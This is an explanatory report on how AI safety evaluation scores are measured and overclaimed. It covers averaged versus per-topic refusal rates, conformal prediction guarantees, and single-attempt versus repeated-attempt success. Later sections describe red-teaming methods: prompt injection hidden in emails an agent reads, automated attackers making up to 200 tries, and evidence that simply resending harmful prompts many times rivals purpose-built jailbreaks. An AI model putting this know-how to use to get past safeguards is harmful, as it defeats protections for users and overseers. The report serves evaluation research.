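# When safety evaluations certify a weaker property than the claim they are cited for

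## What a safety evaluation measures and what a safety claim says

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI system behaves in some unwanted way, such as helping a user commit fraud. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the test is usually a list of prompts and a rule for scoring the replies. Developers cite the results in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, and outside auditors use them when advising on deployment. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, as examples. By the time a result reaches these readers, it has often become a claim about the system, and that claim can be much stronger than the result supports.

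Suppose a developer sends a model 100 harmful prompts, once each, and the model refuses 99 of them. The developer then writes that the model "reliably refuses harmful requests". The developer hasn't lied, but the claim omits the 100 prompts and so is much broader than the test. It covers every topic, although most of the prompts may have been about drugs and weapons. It also covers every reply the model could give to a prompt, although the developer tried each prompt only once. Because a language model's replies are sampled randomly, it can refuse a prompt one time and comply the next. Finally, the claim covers every user, including people who write in Korean or give a plausible cover story, and every attempt, including the twentieth by someone who keeps asking.

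### How a score is made

Someone first assembles the prompts. The model then produces a response to each, under particular settings. A judge marks each response as safe or unsafe; the judge may be a person, but in large tests it is usually another language model working from a written rubric. Finally someone averages the marks:

score = (1/n) × Σ J(xᵢ, rᵢ)

Here n is the number of prompts, xᵢ is one prompt, rᵢ is the response the model happened to give, and J is 1 if the judge marks the response safe and 0 if not. In the invented case the score is 99/100, or 0.99.

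Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a real score of this type. The company sends the model harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reports the harmless response rate, the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the harm. It describes these tests as measuring "how reliably" the model declines or redirects such requests. "Reliably" is less precise than the rate, and a reader who remembers only that word will not know that the result applies to single-turn conversations in those policy areas and languages.

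The number 0.99 is an *estimate*. Statisticians call what it estimates the estimand, which *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) defines as the quantity a score is intended to estimate. This report uses the plainer term *measured property*. It includes everything one would need to know to repeat the measurement. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts a scheme from the international guidelines for clinical trials, in which four choices define the measured property: the population of cases, how the data are collected and handled, what is measured on each case, and how the results are combined. For the invented test, these might be English prompts like those on the list, one response per prompt with blank responses thrown out, whether the response is a refusal, and a plain average. If the developer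 changes any of the four, the measured property changes, even if the score stays at 0.99.

One set of results can estimate several different properties. NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of a guide to evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Evaluators often report a single percentage without specifying which they mean.

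The *claimed property* is what someone citing the evaluation, who may not have run it, asserts about the system. In this case, the claim is that the system reliably refuses harmful requests. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) distinguish what a source directly measured, what its authors inferred from the measurement, and what the survey cites the source to support. A claim can become stronger either when authors interpret their results or when others cite them.

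Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the difference with a medical trial. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% of those on standard care. These figures are indisputable as a description of the people in the trial. Expecting the same advantage among future patients is an inference that depends on whether the trial was large enough and whether its patients resemble future ones. Calling the treatment "superior" is a further claim, because its side effects or price could make it the worse choice even if it lengthens life. Enrolling ten thousand more patients would make the survival estimate more precise but would provide no more information about side effects.

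### Six kinds of property

A few distinctions explain most of the gaps between measured and claimed properties. Here, p(x) is the probability that the model's response to prompt x is safe, taken over all the responses it might produce. The weight of prompt x in the test is w(x), and the weights sum to 1. The chosen threshold is t, such as 0.99.

| Property | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
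| Marginal | m = Σ w(x)p(x) | The rate of safe responses, averaged over everything in the test. |
| Conditional | m(g) = Σ w(x)p(x) ÷ Σ w(x), with both sums over the prompts in g | The same rate within one group g, such as one topic or one language. |
| Joint | P(A and B) ≥ t | Two things hold of the same response at once, for example that it is harmless and also true. |
| Average-case | m ≥ t | The marginal rate reaches the threshold, whatever happens on particular prompts. |
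| Worst-case | p(x) ≥ t for every x | Even the prompt with the lowest rate reaches the threshold. |
| Top-choice | r*(x) is safe, where r*(x) is the most probable response to x | The model's likeliest answer is safe; its other answers may or may not be. |

Some of these are stronger than others. Suppose three models are given the same 100 equally weighted prompts, the last ten of which concern self-harm. The first three numeric columns give p(x) for each prompt in the group.

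| Model | Prompts 1–90 | Prompts 91–99 | Prompt 100 | Marginal rate | Rate on self-harm | Lowest rate on any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The implications hold only from right to left. If every prompt has a rate of at least 0.99, so do every group of prompts and the whole test, because an average is never smaller than its smallest term. All three models have a marginal rate of 0.99, but Model B gives an unsafe response to one self-harm request in ten, and Model C always gives one to the hundredth prompt. Models B and C have the same rate for self-harm, so breaking the score down by topic would not distinguish them.

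The developer's test would not distinguish the three models either. With one response per prompt, the most likely result for each is 99 safe responses out of 100. Running every prompt several more times would start to distinguish them, because Model A's failures would occur on different prompts from run to run, while Model C's would recur on the same prompts.

The same one-way relation holds for the rest of the list. P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A), so if a joint property meets a threshold, each of its parts does too, but both parts can meet the threshold separately when the joint property does not. Similarly, if every response a model can give is safe, its most likely response is safe, but a model whose most likely response is a refusal may still comply in a considerable share of its other responses.

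Current models show something close to Model C's pattern. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, seven models had average failure rates between 2.3% (Claude Fable 5) and 58.0%. But for three of the prompts, every model gave an unacceptable response in at least two runs out of three. One prompt was about grief after a model update, another was about emotional dependency and discouraged outside help, and the third presented grooming as a request to translate teenage slang. So a model that fails about one time in 43 on average can fail most of the time on a particular prompt in the benchmark.

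Statisticians know the distinction between marginal and conditional guarantees from *conformal prediction*, a method that puts a range around each prediction so that the range contains the true value at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. That 90% is an average over the whole population. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the ranges may miss too often in one subgroup and too seldom in another even when the overall rate is correct. Ideally the 90% would hold for each individual, but no method can guarantee this exactly without assumptions about how the data arise. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) start from this known result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* and look for weaker guarantees that are still useful.

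### The linking assumption

A claim that is stronger than the measurement therefore needs something besides the measurement. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measurement on a set of models F, A stands for additional assumptions, and I is the inference somebody wants to draw. M(F) and A together imply I, but M(F) alone generally does not. A premise that serves as A, by connecting the measured property to the claimed one, is called a *linking assumption*.

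In the invented case, applying the score to every topic assumes that the refusal rate is about the same across topics. Applying it to every sample assumes that the model would nearly always refuse a prompt it refused once. Applying it to every user assumes that other people's wording, language and pretexts make little difference, and applying it to every attempt assumes that persistence does not help users get past refusals. Any of these factual assumptions might be true of some model, but the 99 refusals are not much evidence for them.

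Even generalizing from these 100 prompts to other prompts of the same kind depends on certain conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three that together suffice: the test data are independent of the model (for instance, nobody trained the model on them), they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. When these hold, the average error on the test approximates the expected error on new cases from the same source. Broader inferences, whether to other benchmarks, to the broad task that the benchmark stands for, or to a decision about using the model, need additional and stronger conditions, and more evidence that those conditions hold.

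Their main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers compared image classifiers for years. When a team built a new test set by the original method, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The original results therefore support the claim that one classifier is better than another, but not a claim about how accurately a classifier recognises images in general. Both claims rested on the same evidence, but only the assumption linking that evidence to the narrower, comparative claim held when it was checked.

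A defender of the developer's sentence could fairly reply that all useful claims go beyond the data, and that a report confined to the 100 prompts would help nobody. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a matter of degree and stress that their conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a weaker assumption may be enough. Nor does the gap make the claimed property false, since Model A in the table above nearly fits the developer's sentence. The problem is that the assumption is unstated, so readers cannot assess it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current reporting for the result, which is that resistance to specific prompts is taken for safety in general.

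### Three faults that are not this gap

Safety claims can fail in other ways, and it is easy to confuse these with the gap because they often occur together.

*Sampling noise* is the variation in results that comes from which prompts happen to be drawn. If 100 prompts are a random sample from a larger stock and the model refuses 99, a standard 95% interval for the refusal rate on the whole stock runs from about 94.5% to 99.8%. With 9,900 refusals out of 10,000, the interval shrinks to between 98.8% and 99.2%. The larger sample only makes the estimate of the average refusal rate more precise. The width of the interval also depends on the property being measured. NIST's intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the choice of questions, so two models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider stock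 of questions.

*A wrong judge* corrupts the marks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five safety benchmarks and scored each one's prompts with the judging method of all the others, on 13 open-source models. On the prompts of a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions, its own method marked about 97% of responses unsafe. The method of another benchmark, JailbreakBench, marked 12% unsafe, and these were the very same responses. Such errors can also distort comparisons between models. If α is the true share of unsafe responses, the share a judge will report on average is

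TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the proportion of unsafe responses the judge catches and FPR the proportion of safe ones it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates can still come out at 0.60 and 0.46. This happens if the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on one system, and catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other.

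*A badly chosen concept* makes the scores irrelevant. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which evaluators define unwanted behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A simple program could apply that definition perfectly, but the score would have nothing to do with safety. Real disputes are subtler. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, in one scenario, declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. The company's grading, which it calls deliberately conservative, flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, although they discouraged drug use. Whether they are failures depends on what counts as facilitating harm, and testing more prompts will not settle that. Prompts can also fail to match the concept. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that an earlier study had classified as violations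 of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and found that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two.

A test can be free of all three faults and still not support the claim it is cited for. Chouldechova and colleagues assume a judge that never errs and prompts that are a true sample of what attackers want, then examine a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates (the share of attack goals achieved) of 0.89 and 0.31. The 0.89 came from selecting among 392 responses to each prompt, and the 0.31 from a single response. Both figures could be exactly right and still measure different things. The same problem applies to the invented refusal test. Even with a faultless judge, an agreed definition of harm and enough repetitions to fix the average at precisely 0.99, the developer would have measured the marginal rate very well,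 but the model could still be A, B or C.

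## Overall refusal rates and the rate for each kind of request

Most refusal rates that developers publish are marginal, meaning they average over every topic and language in the test. People who cite them often care about one topic, such as self-harm for a school or synthesis instructions for a drug regulator, and they need the conditional rate, which covers that topic alone. The average limits how often a model can fail on one topic, but often only very loosely.

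### How bad one group can be

Let f be the overall failure rate, which is 1 minus the harmless response rate. Suppose one group of prompts makes up a share w of the test and has the failure rate f(g), while all the other prompts together have the failure rate f(rest). Then

f = w × f(g) + (1 − w) × f(rest)

The last term cannot be negative, so w × f(g) cannot exceed f. Dividing by w, and remembering that no rate exceeds 1, gives the ceiling:

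f(g) ≤ min(1, f/w)

A group's failure rate reaches its maximum, f/w, when the group contains every failure in the test. If the overall failure rate f is 5.33% and the test has 16 topics of equal size, each topic's share w is 1/16, so the maximum is 16 × 5.33%, or about 85%. A model could facilitate harm on about 85% of the prompts about one topic and on no prompts about the other topics, and still have an overall harmless response rate of 94.67%.

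The ceiling rises as groups get smaller, and it reaches 100% once w is no larger than f. If the same test also divides each topic evenly among seven languages, there are 112 combinations of topic and language, each with less than 1% of the prompts. The model could fail on every prompt in five of these combinations, and those failures would still make up less than 5.33% of all prompts.

When the overall failure rate is very low, though, it puts a useful bound on the rate for any single topic. If the overall rate is 0.47% across 16 topics with equal numbers of requests, no topic can have a failure rate above about 7.5%. If there are no failures, the rate is zero for every possible group of requests in the test.

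Real results sometimes reach the ceiling. Anthropic describes a test of Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its automated attacker tried to extract information on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful information on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. The attack success rate, counted as a share of queries, is 1% overall and 2% on the dual-use half, which equals f/w. The concentration is good news here because the failures are in the less dangerous half, but the 1% alone would also have been compatible with two failures on the harmful queries.

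### The single-turn results for Claude Fable 5.1

The 5.33% in the example is also a real figure, the failure rate of Claude Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's test of single harmful messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran the test through the API, its interface for software developers, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before the user's message). It also ran the test on claude.ai, its consumer chat service, with a nearly final version of the real system prompt. Both settings left out the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, such as real-time probes.

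| Model | Harmless, API | Ceiling on failures in one topic, API | Harmless, claude.ai | Ceiling on failures in one topic, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 85% | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 59% | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 53% | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 49% | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 7.4% |
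| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | 47% | not available there | – |

The harmless rates are Anthropic's. The ceilings follow from the bound, assuming the 16 areas carry equal weight. The table describes Anthropic's models as of September 2026. The company has since published a system card for a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate of the five on the API, 1.67 percentage points below Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. This explains only the gap between the two models, not all of Fable 5.1's failures, but it lets us estimate roughly how uneven the topics are. If illegal substances account for more than half of the gap, they lower the overall rate by more than 0.83 points. Because the topic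 has a sixteenth of the weight, Fable 5.1's rate on it must be at least 13 points lower than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 must therefore have failed on at least 13% of these requests, even if Opus 5 failed on none. Under the bound, it failed on at most 85%.

On child safety, by contrast, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on the API was 99.90%. If the topics are weighted equally, the best-handled and worst-handled topics are therefore at least 13 points apart, although the overall rate is 94.67%. Publishing the rate for a strong topic tells readers little about the others. If child safety is one of the 16 areas, knowing its rate lowers the highest possible failure rate for each of the other 15 only from 85.3% to 85.2%. The weak topics' rates are the ones worth publishing, because those topics account for most of the failures.

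Anthropic graded conservatively and counted many harm-reduction replies about drugs as failures. A more lenient judge would have reported a higher harmless rate. The increase would have been larger for drugs than for topics such as election fraud, where replies rarely include harm-reduction advice. Some of the apparent weakness on illegal substances may therefore be due to strict grading. If the judge overcounts failures and misses none, the true overall failure rate is below 5.33%, and the ceilings in the table still hold for the true rates.

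The weakness appeared in more than one release. Three weeks later, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5.5 as broadly comparable to Opus 5 on its standard evaluations of this kind, with a slightly lower single-turn harmless rate. The difference again came mainly from requests about illegal substances.

The average also depends on which topics the test covers. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added illegal and controlled substances as a category and split suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of that model's system card. The model's overall harmless rate was 97.84%, 1.4 points below that of Claude Opus 4.6. If all topics count equally, a model that scores 99% on each of 15 topics drops to 97.8% overall when a sixteenth is added on which it scores 80%, and splitting one topic into two doubles its weight. So unless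 both models took the same version of the test, part of the 1.4-point difference may come from changes to the test. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic notes that the results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it updates its evaluations.

A topic's failure rate can look high by chance because it rests on far fewer prompts than the overall rate. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% in each of 16 topics, and evaluators test 50 prompts per topic. The chance that at least one topic shows a failure rate of 10% or more is about 83%. The worst-scoring of many topics will usually be one with an unlucky sample. Testing that topic again with new prompts can show whether the model is really weaker there. Scores for different topics are also not always comparable. Anthropic reports each risk area separately for its longer, multi-turn conversations, but it warns against comparing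 the scores because each area has its own grading rubric.

### Conformal prediction: a guarantee for the average only

A topic's refusal rate is still an average over all the prompts on that topic. One could divide the prompts further, by language and then by phrasing, until each group held a single prompt. *Conformal prediction*, a method that puts a range around each prediction, shows exactly what goes wrong as the groups get smaller, because theorems establish both its guarantee for the average and the obstacle to any finer guarantee.

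For a language model, the range is a set of candidate answers. The usual procedure starts with n calibration questions whose right answers are known. For each question, the evaluator computes a score that is high when the model rates the right answer poorly, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that answer. The evaluator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the accepted error rate. For a new question, the method returns every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

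With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among them. In 90 of those positions it is at or below the threshold, so the answer set contains the right answer with a probability of 90%. The argument works for any model, however bad. A poor model simply gets larger sets. In symbols, where X is the question, Y its right answer and C(X) the answer set:

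P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Statisticians call this *marginal coverage*. The stronger property, *conditional coverage*, requires the same of each question x separately:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

Suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard. A method that is right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one is right 90% of the time. It satisfies the first inequality exactly, but someone who asks only hard questions never gets a set containing the right answer. This is the f/w bound again, with f and w both 0.1.

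Collecting more calibration questions does not close the gap. Suppose one kind of question turns up once in 100,000 requests, and a developer calibrates on 1,000. There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 is of this kind, in which case the calibration data would look the same whatever the right answers to the rare questions were. A method guaranteed to include the right answer to the rare questions 90% of the time must therefore include each conceivable answer at least 89% of the time, in case that answer is right. The resulting sets would contain nearly every answer and be useless. For any amount of data, some kinds of question are rare enough to cause this problem, and in a large enough space of prompts, nearly every individual prompt is that rare.

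The developer can address this problem by making further assumptions. If they care about a few known groups and have plenty of calibration questions from each, they can compute a separate threshold for every group, and the guarantee then holds within each one. If difficulty varies smoothly with something measurable, they can use questions of similar difficulty in place of one that is missing from the calibration data. These linking assumptions may be reasonable, but the calibration data alone do not establish them. Refusal tests depend on similar assumptions.

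### How uneven factual accuracy is in practice

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured how far a single threshold misses its target for particular groups, and how much an adjustable one helps. They had models write long answers on eight topics, 300 per topic, and split the answers into individual claims. A filter then used the threshold to delete the claims about which the model was most uncertain. An answer counted as right only if every remaining claim was true, and the target was 80% of answers. With one threshold for all topics, Gemma-3 12B hit the target almost exactly on average, but its rate was 87.7% for movies and 65.1% for artworks.

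Their alternative trains a small neural network to predict the right threshold from a numerical summary of the prompt, without being given the prompt's topic. The rates for the eight topics then ranged from 77.7% to 81.4%. The proof still covers only the average, so the similarity across topics is an experimental result and might not hold for other topics. The results also varied more from one random split of the data to the next. To meet the guarantee, both versions of the filter delete about four-fifths of the true claims while removing the false ones.

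*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) evaluates sets of complete answers. The model answers a question several times, a second model scores the answers, and the method keeps those with good enough scores. A set counts as right if it contains at least one correct answer, which is a much weaker requirement than having no false claims. The method loosens the score threshold for prompts that look difficult. On the maths and image-caption tests, it treats a prompt as more difficult when the second model gives its answers worse scores on average.

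| Test | Target | Overall rate, one threshold | Worst group, one threshold | Worst group, adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, five levels of difficulty (Ye and colleagues) | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 88.8% |
| Trivia questions, two groups (Ye and colleagues) | 75% | 74.9% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Image captions, five levels of difficulty (Ye and colleagues) | 97% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 95.2% |
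| Long answers by Gemma-3 12B, eight topics (Rubashevskii and colleagues) | 80% | 80.0% | 65.1% | 77.7% |
| Long answers by Mistral 7B, eight topics (Rubashevskii and colleagues) | 80% | 80.1% | 73.3% | 79.0% |

The two papers compute the worst group differently, so the gaps in the first three rows are not directly comparable with those in the last two. Ye and colleagues averaged the lowest group score from each random split, which gives a lower figure than averaging each topic across splits and then taking the lowest average. The models are all small and open, the newest from 2025, and the percentages do not apply to current systems.

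With one threshold, the method failed on 4.9% of the maths problems overall. Each difficulty level makes up a fifth of the test, so the failure rate in the worst level could have been at most 24.6%. It was about 20%, close to that maximum, so the worst level accounted for roughly four-fifths of all the failures.

The adaptive method helped on the hardest fifth, but 88.8% is still well short of the 95% target. This doesn't contradict the paper's theorem, which guarantees the target for any population made by reweighting the prompts with certain smooth functions of difficulty, in this case quadratic ones. Selecting the hardest fifth requires a sharp cutoff in difficulty, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. It is unclear how much the formal correction contributed. Learning a threshold that depends on difficulty, without the correction, brought the worst group to 88.5%, and keeping a single answer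 per problem brought it to 86.5%.

On the trivia questions, the worst group came within one percentage point of the target, but Ye and colleagues measured this on the two groups they had built into the method. When they ran the method at a target of 70% with a simpler description of each prompt, the worst group reached only 53.2%, compared with 69.2% using the description they had chosen. Meeting the target for one set of groups is therefore weak evidence that the method will meet it for a different set.

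A second theorem by Ye and colleagues, headed "PAC conditional coverage" ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), states that the threshold computed from the calibration data in hand will, with high probability, reach the target. This improves on the ordinary guarantee, which also averages over all the calibration sets that one might have drawn. But "conditional" here refers only to the calibration data. The guarantee still averages over prompts, so the heading does not mean that the target holds for each prompt, or for each kind of prompt.

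### When the average is what matters

Someone responsible for a system with millions of users may object that only the total number of harmful responses matters to the public. If a million harmful requests arrive and the model fails on 5.33% of them, it gives 53,300 harmful responses, whether the failures cluster in one topic or spread over sixteen.

This is correct under conditions that one can write down. Let q be the probability that the model fails on a request and h the harm that results if it does, both of which vary from request to request. The expected harm per request is

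E[q × h] = E[q] × E[h] + Cov(q, h)

where E is the average over the requests people really send, and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the model fails more often on the more harmful requests. The average failure rate gives the total if the covariance is zero, for instance because every failure does about the same damage. It also has to be an average over real requests.

The covariance can easily dominate. Suppose that failures on one topic out of 16 do ten times as much harm as failures on any other, and that each topic gets the same number of requests. Two models both fail on 5.33% of requests, one evenly across all topics and the other only on the most harmful topic. The second does 6.4 times as much harm. If its failures were all on one of the milder topics instead, it would do less harm than the first. Concentrated failures can therefore do more or less harm than evenly spread ones,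 and the average failure rate doesn't show which.

The choice of weights matters just as much. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1 fails more often than Opus 5 on the API and less often on claude.ai. If these were the only two settings, Fable 5.1 would have the lower overall failure rate as long as less than about 37% of harmful requests came through the API, and Opus 5 would have the lower rate if more did. Which model is "safer overall" therefore depends on how customers' harmful requests are split between the two settings, which no refusal test measures.

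Users can also change the mix of requests that an overall refusal rate averages over. People seldom switch topics because a model refuses, since someone who wants to make a drug has little use for instructions on election fraud. But they can easily switch languages or rephrase the request. If a determined user can choose a feature of the request, the relevant figure is closer to the failure rate for the weakest group than to the average, because such users will end up making the requests that the model handles worst. The average over real use is still the right basis for a total when users cannot choose the feature, though it doesn't show how well the model protects a person in crisis who asks only about self-harm.

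The overall failure rate is enough for some decisions. A company can estimate how many incidents its reviewers will have to handle next month by multiplying the failure rate on a random sample of its own traffic by the expected number of requests, without knowing which kinds of request fail. But a test designed to cover 16 policy areas is not a random sample of traffic. To estimate total harm from its results, an evaluator needs the failure rate for each area, weighted by how often people ask about that area and how much damage a failure does.

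## Success on one attempt and success over many attempts

The failure rates discussed so far describe a single attempt. But people who get a refusal can ask again, and a program can ask thousands of times. How much repetition helps depends on whether the model fails occasionally on every prompt or every time on a few. The average failure rate can be the same in both cases.

Models A and C from the opening example both fail on 1% of single attempts. Model A's failures are spread evenly over the 100 prompts, while Model C's all occur on the hundredth. If someone tries each prompt 100 times, about 63 of the prompts will produce at least one unsafe response from Model A, but only one will from Model C.

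### The arithmetic of repetition

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a prompt gets an unsafe response (the reverse of the earlier p(x), which was the chance of a safe one). If attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all get safe responses is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one unsafe response is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Over 100 attempts, Model A's probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63, on each prompt. Model C's is 1 on the hundredth prompt and 0 on the others, regardless of the number of attempts. Averaging over the prompts gives the rate for the whole test. Model B falls in between.

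| Model | Prompts with a failure in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| B: ten prompts fail 10% of the time | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| C: one prompt always fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Models A and C are the extremes. As p rises, 1 − (1 − p)^k climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so its average over prompts is highest when every prompt has the same p and lowest when p is 0 on some prompts and 1 on the others. If the average failure rate on single attempts is m, the share of prompts that fail at least once in k attempts is between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. With m at 1% and k at 100, the range is 1% to 63%. Measuring m more precisely does not narrow this range. Evaluators need to report how p varies across prompts because only that information does.

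Evaluators often already have the data to measure success over many attempts. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each on Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The published refusal rate is 90.3%, so 59 of the 610 runs were not refusals. Those 59 could have come from as few as six requests or as many as 59, so the share of requests that the model failed to refuse at least once in ten tries could be anywhere from 10% to 97%. A count of failures for each request would give the exact figure without new runs.

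The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and someone who resends the same message to a model whose replies vary little will do worse.

### How much of an attack's success is repetition

The published attack comparison mentioned earlier has this problem, since it compares a best-of-392 rate of 0.89 with a single-response rate of 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a prompt with a 1% chance of success on one attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. They also tested how much repetition alone could achieve.

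One of these used the original study's 100 harmful prompts and two sizes of Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. The original study compared sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words, and concluded that some made the models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings. The one-shot rate, the success rate for single responses, stayed near 0.2 under all but the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

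The spread of p across prompts explains the difference. Under the less random settings, many prompts had almost no chance of success, like 99 of Model C's prompts. More randomness raised some of these chances slightly above zero but lowered the chances for many other prompts, so the average hardly moved. Even a small chance per attempt makes success much more likely over 49 attempts, so the models became more like Model A. The claim that the more random settings made the models "more vulnerable" is therefore true for someone who tries 49 times but mostly false for someone who tries once.

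The other experiment compared plain repetition with purpose-built attacks. An earlier study had tested 17 attack methods, counting a prompt as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but had given the unaltered prompts only one attempt each. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the best method had a success rate of 0.88, most of the 17 scored below 0.6, and the unaltered prompts scored 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered prompts 50 times each, with highly random sampling, the success rate was 0.83.

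The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so their order means little. The 0.83 also doesn't measure danger, because many prompts in this set ask for nothing clearly forbidden. But on these figures, most of the best method's apparent advantage over the unaltered prompts came from the 49 extra attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports a best-of-k rate for a new attack should show that the attack beats repeating the unaltered prompt k times. They also found that readers often can't correct for the extra attempts themselves, because many studies define the success rate ambiguously and leave its computation out of their published code.

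### Prompt injection, counted by attempt and by scenario

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read while working for a user, such as an email in an inbox the user wants summarised. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to its public competitions.

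| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

When p is small, 1 − (1 − p)^k is close to k × p, so 15 attempts can multiply a low success rate by almost 15. Here they multiplied it by ten to twelve. The three models keep the same order at every k, so any column can be used to choose between them. But the rate for one attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker, since it is about a tenth of the rate for 15.

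Anthropic also describes tests with an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Each scenario combines one task with one place to hide an instruction. For these tests, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The results below are for models that reason before acting and were tested without Anthropic's detectors for injected instructions. The browsing test used a fixed set of attacks with ten attempts per scenario. The last column is calculated from the formula.

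| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Expected if all scenarios were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 40 |
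| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 |
| Web browsing | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 |
| Web browsing | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 21 |

Against the earlier coding attacker, Opus 5 does better than Fable 5.1 in both successful attempts and broken scenarios, but its lead is much larger in attempts. The attacker succeeded on 3.5 times as many attempts against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but broke only 15% more scenarios. In the scenarios it broke, about 12% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 4% against Opus 5. So an attacker with one or two tries would find Opus 5 considerably harder to break, while one with 200 tries would break most scenarios with either model.

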